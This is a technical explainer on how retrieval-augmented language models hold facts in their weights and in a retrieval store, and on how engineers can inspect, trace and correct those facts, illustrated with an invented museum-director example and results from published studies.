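# Auditing and correcting what retrieval-augmented language models know

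## How a language model combines weights with a retrieval store

A retrieval-augmented language model is connected to a searchable collection of documents. When a user asks a question, the system searches the collection, adds the best-matching passages to the question, and has the model answer from the combined text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not get from training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

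A retrieval-augmented system can hold facts in the model's weights and in a retrieval store. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model computes its output. The store is an external collection that the system searches while answering. An editor can read an entry in the store and rewrite it. Facts in the weights have no separate entries, so engineers have to use indirect methods to test for, locate and change them.

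In an invented example, Lind directed the Halden Museum for years before Reyes took over. A language model trained before the change learned from old news stories and museum pages that Lind was the director. The museum has since added an updated staff page naming Reyes to the retrieval store. When a visitor asks who runs the museum, the system has Lind's name in its weights and Reyes's name in the retrieval store.

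### Next words, weights and vectors

A language model computes probabilities for the next word, or more exactly for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

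Answering a question is the same operation, with the question as the text so far and the answer as its continuation.

Training adjusts the weights over a very large body of text so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The model learns facts as a by-product. It predicts the old news stories better if its weights favour "Lind" after "the director of the Halden Museum is", so training pushes them that way. Researchers call what a model can produce from its weights alone parametric knowledge. This knowledge can be wrong, and then there is no obvious place to fix it. In *Representing and Using Knowledge in NLP*, a Stanford lecture, Guu gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 completed a sentence about the part of the intestine that Crohn's disease most often affects with "the rectum", but the right answer is the ileum. Guu then asks where in the weights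 the error is.

The context is the text the model receives when it answers: instructions, the conversation so far, the question and any retrieved entries. Changing the context changes the output but not the weights, and it has no lasting effect. If the next user's context lacks the staff page, the model answers as though the page did not exist.

Searching by meaning relies on embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. The network is trained so that texts with similar uses get vectors that lie close together. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalization through Memorization* that any English speaker expects the same next words after "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote", even without knowing what those words are. A good embedding puts the two phrases near each other. Nearest-neighbour search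 finds the stored vectors closest to a given one. Comparing against every stored vector is slow in a large collection, so practical systems use approximate methods that skip most of the comparisons.

### One question, step by step

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation". The system it describes is small by present standards but has all the parts of a retrieval-augmented model.

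The documents must be split into entries before the system can answer questions. Lewis and colleagues cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 100-word passages, which gave 21 million entries, and used a neural network to compute a vector for each. The vectors, arranged for fast search, form the index. Where the cuts fall affects how useful the entries are. If the museum's page is cut in the wrong place, one entry ends with the museum's name and the next begins "She succeeded Lind in March", and neither is much use alone. Overlapping the passages reduces this problem. OpenAI's file-search tool cuts documents by default into chunks of 800 tokens, of which 400 overlap with the neighbouring chunk, and developers can set the maximum chunk size from 100 to 4,096 tokens.

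When the visitor's question arrives, a second network, the query encoder, turns it into a vector of the same length as those in the index. The retriever, the component that selects entries, scores each entry by the dot product of the two vectors: multiply matching numbers and add up the results. In the notation of Lewis and colleagues, for a question $x$ and an entry $z$ with vectors $\mathbf{q}(x)$ and $\mathbf{d}(z)$,

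$$p(z\mid x)\propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

This comparison is fairly crude. A network that processed the question and the entry together would measure the match more accurately, but as Guu explains, it would have to run once per entry for every new question, which is impractical with millions of entries. The system computes the entry vectors only once and reuses them for every question. Many systems recover some of the lost precision with a reranker, a slower model that reorders only the short list returned by the fast search.

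Older retrievers count shared words instead of comparing vectors, usually with a scoring rule called BM25. They miss paraphrases, but Tang and colleagues consider them the safer choice for rare strings such as proper names and identifiers. When Lewis and colleagues tried BM25 in their own system, the share of exactly matching answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, a fact-checking set full of named people and places, BM25 was slightly ahead, 75.1% against 74.5%. Word matching does well on phrases like "Halden Museum". Many systems now run both kinds of search and merge the rankings.

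The system then takes the highest-ranked entries and places them in the context. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten during training. They joined each one separately to the question, ran the model once per entry, and weighted the results by retrieval score, so that in one version of their system the probability of an answer $y$ was

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

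where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The usual practice today is simpler: put all the chosen entries into one prompt, up to 20 chunks by default in OpenAI's file search.

Finally, the model continues the text. It does not have to copy from the entries. The staff page in the context raises the probability of "Reyes", the weights still raise the probability of "Lind", and the output depends on both.

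### Where retrieved text can enter

Placing entries in the context as plain text requires the least change to the model. It works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt, including models whose weights the developer cannot see. The computation required grows with the amount of text, since the model has to process every retrieved passage again for each question.

Retrieved text can also be fed into the network's internal layers instead of the prompt. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes a model called RETRO that works this way. RETRO divides its input into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database for similar chunks and retrieves them along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its original document, since those tokens can help predict what comes next in the input. A small separate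 network encodes the retrieved text. An operation called cross-attention then mixes the encodings into the model's internal activations at every third layer from the sixth onwards, where they influence the prediction of the next chunk. Searching a database of two trillion tokens took 10 milliseconds per query.

With that database, RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of test text, using 25 times fewer parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues also found that with retrieval switched off, RETRO did only a little worse than an ordinary model trained without a database. This suggests that RETRO's weights still held much of what they would have held without a database, rather than leaving it to the database. However, the test measured general text prediction, not factual recall. (Other researchers have since trained models specifically to leave facts out of their weights.)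 RETRO's design requires changes to the architecture and fresh training, which has limited its spread.

The last place retrieved information can enter is the output. Systems such as the kNN-LM of Khandelwal and colleagues blend the model's next-word probabilities with a second set derived from similar stored contexts, without changing the model's own computation.

Tang and colleagues list another option that falls between the two memories, which is to train a small set of weight changes for each document and merge the retrieved document's changes into the model at answer time. This method requires access to the weights and enormous storage.

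### Searching only when the model asks for it

The 2020 design ran a search for every question. Many current systems let the model either write a search request as part of its output or answer directly. *Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on training retrievers for such systems, describes the search loop. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning about what information is missing, then a query. The retriever adds passages to the context, and the next turn begins. In *Agentic-R*, the loop ends when the model judges that it has enough information and writes the answer.

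Commercial products work in much the same way. Anthropic's Claude models determine when to use its web search tool and can search several times within one request. According to OpenAI, models on its current interface also choose when to search, while an older interface always searches before answering. OpenAI says the typical trigger is a request for information from after the model's training cutoff.

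That trigger works badly for the museum question. Nothing in "Who is the director of the Halden Museum?" indicates that the post has changed hands, and the model can answer fluently from its weights. If it does so without searching, the corrected staff page has no effect. How often this happens will vary by model, but it is a concern because Tang and colleagues describe models as poor judges of the limits of their own knowledge. An engineer who has updated an entry therefore still has to check whether the system searched and whether the search returned that entry.

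### Inspection, tracing and correction

Inspection means finding out what the store and the weights contain. An auditor inspects the store by searching it and reading the entries. In the museum's case, the staff page names Reyes. The basic way to inspect the weights is a closed-book test, in which the auditor asks the model the question with retrieval switched off and no documents supplied. In this test, the model answers Lind.

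Neither check is enough to predict what the whole system will answer, and that answer doesn't show what each part holds, so the weights, the store and the full system each need their own test. The full system can correctly answer "Reyes" even if its weights still hold "Lind". A system can also be right without finding the answer in the store. Lewis and colleagues found that their model answered correctly in 11.8% of Natural Questions cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages rather than from the weights, but a system that could only copy from its passages would have scored zero.

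Tracing means finding where a particular answer came from. A log of the retrieved entries lists possible sources, but it does not establish that the model used any particular one. OpenAI, for example, lets developers request the full list of web addresses consulted for an answer, which is often longer than the list of citations shown to the reader. If the answer came from the weights, its sources are training documents, which no search log records.

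An answer may also draw on both the store and the weights. Lewis and colleagues had their system write a quiz clue about Hemingway and measured how much each retrieved passage contributed to each word. The passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* contributed most at the word "Sun", and its influence then faded for the rest of the title. A version of the model without retrieval completed the title when given "The Sun", so the weights could supply the rest once the store had supplied the cue.

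Correction is the most demanding task because the model must use the new fact wherever it is relevant. That includes the original question, rewordings of it ("Who runs the Halden?"), requests that depend on the fact without asking for it (draft a loan request addressed to the museum's director), and reasoning that relies on it (does the director of the Halden Museum also sit on the city's arts board?). The model should not name Lind as the current director in any of these cases. Lind is still the right answer to a question about who held the post before Reyes, so erasing the name would also be a mistake.

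### The case for retrieval

Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give the fullest explanation of why a retrieval store should make auditing and correction easier. Their position paper, *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, argues that retrieval-augmented models should replace models that rely on weights alone. Three of their reasons bear on these tasks.

Updating is easier, they argue, because operators can add, remove or replace documents without further training. Lewis and colleagues had already changed their system's answers by swapping one year's Wikipedia index for another's. Verification is easier because the system can show the passages it retrieved, and a person or a program can compare the answer with them. Opting out also becomes practical, because the operator can delete a text from the store if someone objects to its use. When a text has been used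 in training, it is hard even to establish which training examples are responsible for an output.

Asai and colleagues report that existing systems still produce statements that no retrieved passage supports, and that irrelevant passages make their output worse. They attribute part of this to the now standard practice of pasting passages into the prompt of a model that was not trained with retrieval, which they regard as a shallow connection between retrieval and the model.

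All three advantages are properties of the store, and the system shares them only to the extent that its answers depend on the store. In the paper's notation, an ordinary model computes $y=f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the question, $\theta$ is the weights and $y$ is the output. A retrieval-augmented model computes $y=f_\theta(x,z)$, where $z$ is the retrieved text, so its output can still depend on the weights. The museum's editor has changed $z$ but not $\theta$. An engineer can test whether that is enough by altering or deleting an entry and checking whether the answers change accordingly.

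## Learning by storing cases and learning by abstracting from them

Machine learning had two ways of using past examples long before language models were connected to document stores. In instance-based learning, a program keeps its examples and handles a new case by finding stored ones that resemble it. Abstracted learning compresses the examples into general parameters or rules, and the program no longer consults them. Researchers also call these approaches lazy and eager, respectively, because an instance-based program does nearly all its work when a question arrives, while an abstracting program does most of it during training.

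Training a language model is eager learning on a huge scale, while a retrieval store uses lazy learning. The store keeps the Halden Museum's staff page as an identifiable case. The old news stories about Lind remain only as small adjustments to numbers in the model, which it also uses for millions of other sentences.

### Nearest neighbours and the value of exceptions

The basic instance-based method is k-nearest neighbours. The program stores every training example with its correct label. Given a new case, it measures the distance to each stored example, takes the $k$ closest and returns the commonest label among them. IB1, an algorithm that Aha, Kibler and Albert published in 1991, is a plain version, usually run with $k=1$. If a list of features describes each example, the distance between examples $X$ and $Y$ is a weighted count of mismatches:

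$$\Delta(X,Y)=\sum_i w_i\,\delta(x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\delta$ is 0 if the two values of a feature match and 1 if they differ. IB1 gives every feature the same weight $w_i$.

Zavrel and Daelemans, in *Memory-Based Learning*, applied the method to deciding whether a phrase belongs with the verb or the noun before it. In "I ate pizza with a fork", the last phrase belongs with the verb, but in "I ate pizza with cheese" it belongs with the noun. Their program reduces each sentence to four features, so its store might hold (ate, pizza, with, fork) with the label "verb" and (ate, pizza, with, cheese) with the label "noun". A new case, "ate salad with a fork", differs from the fork example in one feature and from the cheese example in two, so the program labels it "verb" without using or deriving a rule about cutlery.

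An eager program for the same task might build a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the features. It would usually prune branches that rest on very few examples, because these may be errors. The consensus was that such forgetting improves accuracy on new cases. Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel found otherwise for language in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*. Their four tasks were pronouncing written words, tagging parts of speech, attaching phrases as above, and finding noun phrases, each with between about 24,000 and just over a million examples. When they deleted exceptional examples from an instance-based program's store, its accuracy on new cases tended to fall. Decision trees often did worse than the instance-based program with its full store, and the more they abstracted, the more accuracy they lost.

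Their explanation is that exceptions in language tend to come in small groups, which the pruning methods couldn't tell from noise. For example, "ea" sounds different in most words than it does in "heart", so a program might discard "heart" as an oddity and then mispronounce "hearth".

A museum director's name is even more of an exception, because no general fact about museums predicts it. A learner can get it right only by retaining something specific to that museum. Names, dates and office-holders are therefore well suited to a store of cases. But Daelemans and colleagues compared stores with decision trees, and a large neural network has far more room for exceptions than a pruned tree, so the experiments don't show that weights are bad at such facts.

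The weights $w_i$ in the distance formula complicate the picture. Zavrel and Daelemans set them by information gain, which measures how much knowing one feature reduces the uncertainty about the label:

$$w_i=\frac{H(C)-\sum_v P(v)\,H(C\mid v)}{si(i)}$$

$H(C)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the labels, $v$ runs over the values that feature $i$ can take, and the divisor $si(i)$ offsets a bias towards features with many values. In the phrase puzzle, the preposition got a weight of 0.10 and the other three features 0.03 each, so a mismatch on the preposition outweighs mismatches on the other three combined. This weighting raised accuracy only from 83.7% to 84.1%. It mattered more when the program had to guess the part of speech of unfamiliar words. There, adding features lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 85.9% with equal weights but raised it from 88.3% to 89.8% with information gain weights.

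The program computes these weights from the whole training set, so its measure of similarity is itself an abstraction. If an editor deletes an example, the program can no longer retrieve it, but the example's small influence on the weights remains until someone recomputes them.

### How the kNN-LM blends a store with a model

The kNN-LM of Khandelwal and colleagues uses nearest neighbours to predict the next word. It is useful for studying correction because an engineer can calculate exactly what each stored entry contributes to an answer, which isn't possible when a model reads passages in its prompt.

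To build the store, the engineer runs a trained language model over a collection of texts and saves a key and a value at every position. The key is a vector $f(c)$ of 1,024 numbers, taken from inside the model's last layer, that represents the preceding context $c$. The value is the word that came next. The sentence "The director of the Halden Museum is Reyes" produces an entry whose key represents the first seven words and whose value is "Reyes", along with an entry for each of the other words. Wikipedia text of 103 million tokens therefore produces 103 million entries.

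At answer time, the model computes $f(x)$ for the current context $x$, and the system finds the set $\mathcal{N}$ of nearest keys (1,024 of them in the main experiments). It turns the distances $d$ into next-word probabilities, with closer neighbours counting for more:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)\propto\sum_{(k_i,v_i)\in\mathcal{N}}\mathbb{1}[y=v_i]\;e^{-d(k_i,\,f(x))}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y=v_i]$ is 1 when the neighbour's stored word is $y$ and 0 otherwise. A word that no neighbour supplies gets zero. The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

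$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the store's share of the prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues chose it by testing on held-out text and applied the same value to every word. On the Wikipedia collection, 0.25 worked best.

Suppose that the museum's system uses $\lambda=0.25$, and that the weights give Lind a probability of 0.5 and Reyes 0.3. Three entries are close enough to matter. Two have the value "Reyes", at distances 1 and 2, and a leftover entry from an old page has the value "Lind", at distance 3. Their raw scores are $e^{-1}\approx0.368$, $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ and $e^{-3}\approx0.050$. Dividing by the total gives Reyes 0.91 and Lind 0.09 in the store's distribution. The blend is then

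$$p(\text{Reyes})=0.25\times0.91+0.75\times0.3\approx0.45$$

$$p(\text{Lind})=0.25\times0.09+0.75\times0.5\approx0.40$$

So Reyes wins narrowly, even though the weights alone favour Lind. The table shows the result if an editor deletes the leftover entry, or if the weights favour Lind more strongly.

| Weights: Lind / Reyes | Entries in reach | Blend: Lind | Blend: Reyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 | two for Reyes, one for Lind | 0.40 | 0.45 |
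| 0.5 / 0.3 | Reyes only | 0.375 | 0.475 |
| 0.8 / 0.1 | Reyes only | 0.60 | 0.325 |

Deleting the last wrong entry still leaves Lind with 0.375, all of it from the weights. In the bottom row, the system still answers Lind even though every entry it can retrieve is correct.

The formula also gives the limit of what correcting the store can do. If all the neighbours say Reyes, Reyes wins only when

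$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}>p_{\text{LM}}(\text{Lind})-p_{\text{LM}}(\text{Reyes})$$

With $\lambda=0.25$ the left side is one third, so a fully corrected store loses whenever the weights favour Lind by more than that. If $\lambda$ is above one half, unanimous neighbours always win. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.65 worked best when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted the text of books, using a store made from books. A setting that high would fix the museum's problem, but it would also let unanimously wrong entries override correct weights.

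### What the stored cases contribute

Khandelwal and colleagues measured their system by perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is effectively choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Adding a store made from the model's own training text cut perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. For a model trained on 100 million tokens, adding a store of about 3 billion tokens cut it from 19.59 to 13.73. Training the same kind of model on all 3 billion tokens gave 15.17, so retrieving from the larger text worked better here than training on it.

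When they examined individual predictions, the store helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. In a passage about a singer's role in an opera by Bizet, the model alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, while the neighbours gave it 0.624. This fits what Daelemans and colleagues found about exceptions.

Remembering particular cases seems to account for only part of the improvement. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) replaced a store of nearly 150 million entries with a small trained table containing one vector for each of the 33,000 items in the vocabulary. The table took its input from the same internal point in the model as the store's keys, and it recovered about 55% of the improvement without retrieval. Much of the benefit apparently came from predicting the next word from two layers of the network instead of one. Approximate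 search also did better than exact search (a perplexity of 19.17 against 19.74), possibly because the imprecision keeps the system from fitting its stored text too closely.

They also blended the base model with a copy trained until it overfitted the training text, with no improvement. Khandelwal and colleagues had similarly blended in a network that predicted every word of its training set correctly, which improved perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. A network can evidently memorise the cases, but this doesn't let it apply them to similar contexts as the store does.

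The stored cases still account for some of the improvement. Xu, Alon and Neubig found that perplexity kept falling as they added entries, up to the full store. Perplexity also averages over all words, most of which aren't names or facts, so the small table may have recovered much less than 55% of the benefit on facts. For an auditor, the result is mainly a warning that better prediction with a store attached doesn't prove that a system's answers come from the entries.

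In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) attached stores to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A store made entirely from mathematics textbooks raised one model's accuracy at classifying film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%. In one such case they inspected, the retrieved words did express a positive sentiment but came from contexts unrelated to the review. Geng and colleagues call the success coincidental.

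They mainly asked whether better recall also improves reasoning. On simple classification tasks, the stores mostly helped, though often by a point or less. On tasks that need several pieces of information, the stores mostly made no difference or hurt performance. For Llama 2, the oldest of the three models, a store of Wikipedia, news and reviews cut accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems from 14.8% to 12.1%. All three models did slightly worse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different articles.

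One question was which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. Without the store, the model answered correctly. With it, the system retrieved contexts about *Stargate* actors and named one who fitted only that half of the question. Another question was which supermarket chain is the largest in the UK. One retrieved neighbour had the words "supermarket giant" just before "Asda", and the system answered Asda instead of Tesco.

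Better retrieval would fix part of this. Geng and colleagues built stores in which the right answer was always among the neighbours. With Llama 3, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, but the systems still missed about half the questions. The kNN-LM can only raise the probability of a word that followed a similar context. It has no step for inferring something from two entries together, such as whether the museum's new director also sits on the city's arts board. The test covers only small models and stores of at most 610 million tokens, and it provides little evidence about systems that put passages into the prompt, where the model can process several together.

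### A theorem about unseen combinations

A model that can read its retrieved passages may still be limited in what it can learn from stored cases. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that a system whose weights never change can need far more examples than one that learns a rule. Their paper is mainly about agents that save notes for later sessions, but the mathematics applies to any retrieval store.

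Xu, Dai and Zhang draw on complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly set out in 1995. In that theory, the hippocampus quickly records individual episodes, the neocortex slowly builds general knowledge, and consolidation transfers material from the hippocampus to the neocortex, largely during sleep. Xu, Dai and Zhang compare a retrieval store to the hippocampus and the model's weights to the neocortex. Most deployed systems have no equivalent of consolidation. The comparison suggests a design, but it isn't evidence about how language models behave, so the argument has to rest on the theorem.

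The theorem concerns a field with $k$ basic concepts and a correct answer for each pair of them, such as the interaction between two drugs. There are $N=k(k-1)/2$ pairs. A retrieval system stores the answers for $n$ of these and gets them all right. For a pair it hasn't stored, the model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves. The key assumption is that its accuracy on such pairs is at most some number $\bar\alpha$ below 1. Overall accuracy is then at most

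$$\frac{n}{N}+\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha$$

To reach a target accuracy of $1-\delta$, the system needs at least this many stored pairs:

$$n_R\ge\frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,N$$

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 40% of unseen pairs right and the target is 90%, the store must hold at least 4,125 of the 4,950 pairs. For a fixed $\bar\alpha$ below the target, the number of pairs the store must hold grows with the square of the number of concepts.

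A system that learns by changing its weights faces a different requirement, provided that the rule behind the answers belongs to a known class of rules and that the system uses a suitable learning method. Standard learning theory then says that the number of examples it needs is at most of the order of

$$n_P=O\!\left(\frac{d\log(1/\delta)+\log(1/\beta)}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $d$ measures how varied the class of rules is. The number of concepts appears only if $d$ depends on it. For a rule simple enough that $d$ stays constant, the retrieval system's disadvantage grows with the square of the number of concepts.

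Xu, Dai and Zhang illustrate this with arithmetic on remainders. The answer for two numbers $a$ and $b$ is the remainder when $ab+c$ is divided by a known prime, where $c$ is a secret constant. If 5 and 7 give 40 and the prime is 97, then $c$ must be 5, and that one example determines the answer for every other pair. A store without the rule would need most of the pairs. But the learner in this example already knows the form of the rule and only has to find $c$. A frozen model given the same information in its prompt would also need just one example, provided it could do the subtraction.

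The authors accept this kind of objection. They say that the theorem does not apply once the complete system, including its prompts and any reasoning over retrieved text, reaches the target accuracy on unseen pairs. They also withdraw an earlier attempt to prove that $\bar\alpha$ must stay below 1 for structured rules in general, so anyone using the theorem has to measure $\bar\alpha$. They report no experiment on a frontier model with matched computing budgets. In the comparisons they cite, weights do better on some tasks and retrieval does better on others.

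The theorem also gives weights no advantage when there is no rule to learn. Xu, Dai and Zhang show that if the answers are independent, seeing some of them doesn't help with the rest. Then $d$ is as large as the number of pairs, so a system that changes its weights needs to see nearly all of them too. Facts about who directs each of the world's museums are close to this case. Xu, Dai and Zhang recommend keeping temporary and fast-changing information in a retrieval store, where people can inspect and delete it.

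### Learning from the context and learning from fine-tuning

The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary language model training is the "suitable learning method" it requires. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt that it is in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of invented facts (that is, continued training the finished model on a small set of new texts) or placed the facts in its context. They then asked questions whose answers followed from the facts but didn't appear in them word for word.

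One set described two groups of fictional celebrities. For the first group, the name always came before the description (for example, Daphne Barrington was said to have directed a certain film). For the second, the name came first in some sentences and last in others. The test gave descriptions of people in the first group and asked for their names. With the facts in its context, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to answer with names from the second group, which it had seen at the ends of sentences in training. If an engineer fine-tuned the museum's model on "The director of the Halden Museum is Reyes", the model might likewise fail to name the museum Reyes directs.

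Putting the texts in the context also worked better than fine-tuning on simple logical deductions, but its lead was smaller in other tests. When tested on a connected body of knowledge about 110 categories, with nonsense words replacing the real ones, the fine-tuned model did better than chance at reversing facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts in the training texts gave it another way to find the answer. With either method, the model struggled when the texts gave only one fact about a category and it was asked for everything that followed from that fact. With a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning worked better than putting the texts in the context on some tests, including deductions.

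An exploratory experiment by Lampinen and colleagues comes closer to the theorem. They invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, showed the model some combinations of expression types and tested it on others. With few examples, putting them in context worked better than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew. Scores were very similar on unseen combinations and on new examples of familiar ones. This suggests that a frozen model can sometimes apply a procedure to new combinations, as the paper presenting the theorem acknowledges. The experiment doesn't give a value for $\bar\alpha$ because the scores measured overlap with the correct answer, not exact correctness.

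Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers first had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the facts and added these to the training texts. In many tests, fine-tuning on the expanded texts beat supplying the original facts in the context. So a model can store a fact in its weights in a flexible form, but spelling out the fact's consequences takes extra computation, and anyone who later needs to withdraw the fact must deal with all of those consequences too.

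These results favour the context for correcting a single fact, but nearly all the evidence comes from two sizes of one model that is now far less capable than the best current models. The researchers also put the whole set of facts, or a random eighth of it for the largest sets, directly into the context. A retrieval system has to find the right entry first, and failures to do so would reduce the context's advantage.

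### Where a stored case stops being separate

In the kNN-LM, an auditor can list the neighbours behind a prediction, read the text each one came from, and calculate the effect of deleting any of them. The leftover Lind entry accounted for about 0.02 of Lind's 0.40. The other 0.375 came from the weights, and no similar list exists for it because training on every document that mentioned Lind, and on many that didn't, adjusted the same weights. An auditor can estimate which documents mattered most, but can't remove one and directly calculate the new prediction.

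Retrieval also depends on a learned abstraction, the function $f$ that determines which contexts count as similar, so an entry's text doesn't reveal which questions will retrieve it. In the Asda error, the stored sentence was harmless, but the system treated "supermarket giant" as close to "largest supermarket chain". Editing that sentence might fix one answer, but the function would keep making the same kind of mistake with other entries. In systems that place passages in the prompt, the model that reads them is also learned, and it can misread a correct entry or give it too little weight.

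How much a deletion achieves also depends on what the model trained on. In the first experiment by Khandelwal and colleagues, the store held the same text as the training set. Deleting an entry removes one copy of the information, but the text it came from has already shaped $p_{\text{LM}}$ and $f$. In the experiment with 3 billion tokens in the store, the model had trained on only 100 million of them. Most entries came from articles the model had not trained on, so deleting an article's entries would remove its contribution entirely, though the model could still have learned the same fact from another article.

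## Inspecting and correcting the retrieval store

A well-kept store records the source, date, version and author of each entry's text, and which users may see it. For the Halden Museum's staff page, an auditor might find the sentence naming Reyes, the address of the original web page, a date in March and a note that version 4 replaced version 3.

Many company systems search only the entries that the person asking has permission to open. An auditor with full access may therefore see the staff page at the top of the results even though a visitor's search never returns it. To reproduce a visitor's answer, the auditor has to search with the visitor's permissions.

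A retrieval log records how the system handled one question. A useful log holds the question as the user typed it, the query the system sent, the time, and the versions of the index, the retriever and the model. It also lists the retrieved entries with their ranks and scores, any entries that a reranker or length limit then removed, and the final context and answer. The log has to identify the version of each entry. If an editor rewrites the staff page on Tuesday, a log from Monday that lists only "staff page" will lead the auditor to text that the model never received.

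Reading the logged entries often explains an answer, but not always. *Atlas* (2022), which describes a retrieval-augmented model of the same name, examined the passages retrieved for 50 exam questions that the model had answered correctly. In 26% of cases a passage contained everything needed for the answer, and in another 44% the passages gave at least some useful background. In 2% a passage contained the exam question itself, along with its answer. The remaining 28% had nothing obviously helpful. *Atlas* also tested how much leaked exam questions had helped, by filtering out every passage that might contain one and running the exam again. Accuracy fell only from 56.4% to 55.8%.

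### What stays opaque

An auditor can also print an entry's vector, but none of its hundreds of numbers has a readable meaning on its own. The auditor can calculate that two vectors are close, but this doesn't explain why the network placed them there. The auditor also can't tell from an entry's text which questions will retrieve it, as the Asda error showed. The practical safeguard is a fixed list of test questions, with rewordings, that engineers rerun after every large change, especially a change of embedding model, which gives every entry a new vector.

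Closeness also doesn't separate agreement from contradiction. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared stored facts with restatements and contradictions of them, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Restatements averaged 0.800 and contradictions 0.812. Contradictions can score this high because they may change very little of the text. "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" differ by one number, while a paraphrase may change nearly every word. The small gap between the averages means little, since the comparison rests on 54 pairs and one embedding model, in a draft from the company that makes the memory system it promotes. The heavy overlap between the two groups is more informative, because it means an editor can't tell from a similarity score whether a new entry repeats an old one or replaces it.

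### Absent, not retrieved or not used

Suppose that the museum's system answers "Lind". The new fact may be absent from the store, present but not retrieved, or retrieved but not used, and each fault needs a different repair. The standard measure of retrieval is recall at $k$:

$$\text{recall@}k=\frac{\text{relevant entries among the first }k\text{ results}}{\text{relevant entries in the store}}$$

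If three entries name Reyes and the first five results include two of them, recall at 5 is two thirds. When each question has only one relevant entry, average recall equals the hit rate, the share of questions for which the search found that entry.

To check whether the fact is absent, the auditor searches the text of the store for "Reyes" without using the vectors. If nothing turns up, the auditor checks the original files, since the staff page may exist on the website but have failed to load into the store.

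If the entry is in the store, the auditor looks for it in the log and then repeats the search with a larger $k$. An entry that ranks 40th has a ranking problem, which better wording, a reranker or a larger $k$ may solve. An entry that never appears may lack a vector or be inaccessible to that user, or the approximate search may have skipped it. A slower, exact search will show whether it was skipped. If the log shows no search, the model answered without retrieving anything, and changing the entry won't help.

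If the entry did reach the final context, the auditor can ask the question again with only that entry supplied. If the model now answers "Reyes", the other entries or their order caused the error. If it still answers "Lind", the model either misread the entry or answered from its weights instead.

### Adding, replacing and deleting

An editor can correct a store by adding, replacing or deleting an entry. Adding an entry is safest for the record but is the weakest correction, because the search can still retrieve the old entry instead of the new one. Replacing an entry's text requires a new vector too, or the search will keep matching questions to the old wording. Deleting an entry prevents the search from retrieving it but also removes evidence of what the system used to tell people, and a determined user may still be able to infer the deleted fact from neighbouring entries.

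The early evidence that such changes work comes from experiments that replaced the whole index at once. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 positions, such as president of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held each position, first with a Wikipedia index from 2016 and then with one from 2018, without changing the weights. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. It named the 2018 leader in 4% of answers with the 2016 index, and the 2016 leader in 12% of answers with the 2018 index. Some of that 12% may have come from the weights, but some may have come from the index, because 2018 articles often mention the previous leader as well.

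The test in *Atlas* can partly separate these explanations. *Atlas* used questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott plays for, and kept 806 for testing. It fine-tuned one copy of the model on 248 similar questions with the 2017 answers and another with the 2020 answers, then tested each copy once with Wikipedia from 2017 and once with Wikipedia from 2020.

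| Fine-tuned on | Index during the test | Gave the 2017 answer | Gave the 2020 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 answers | 2017 | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| 2017 answers | 2020 | 10.2% | 53.1% |
| 2020 answers | 2017 | 50.1% | 4.2% |
| 2020 answers | 2020 | 3.5% | 60.5% |

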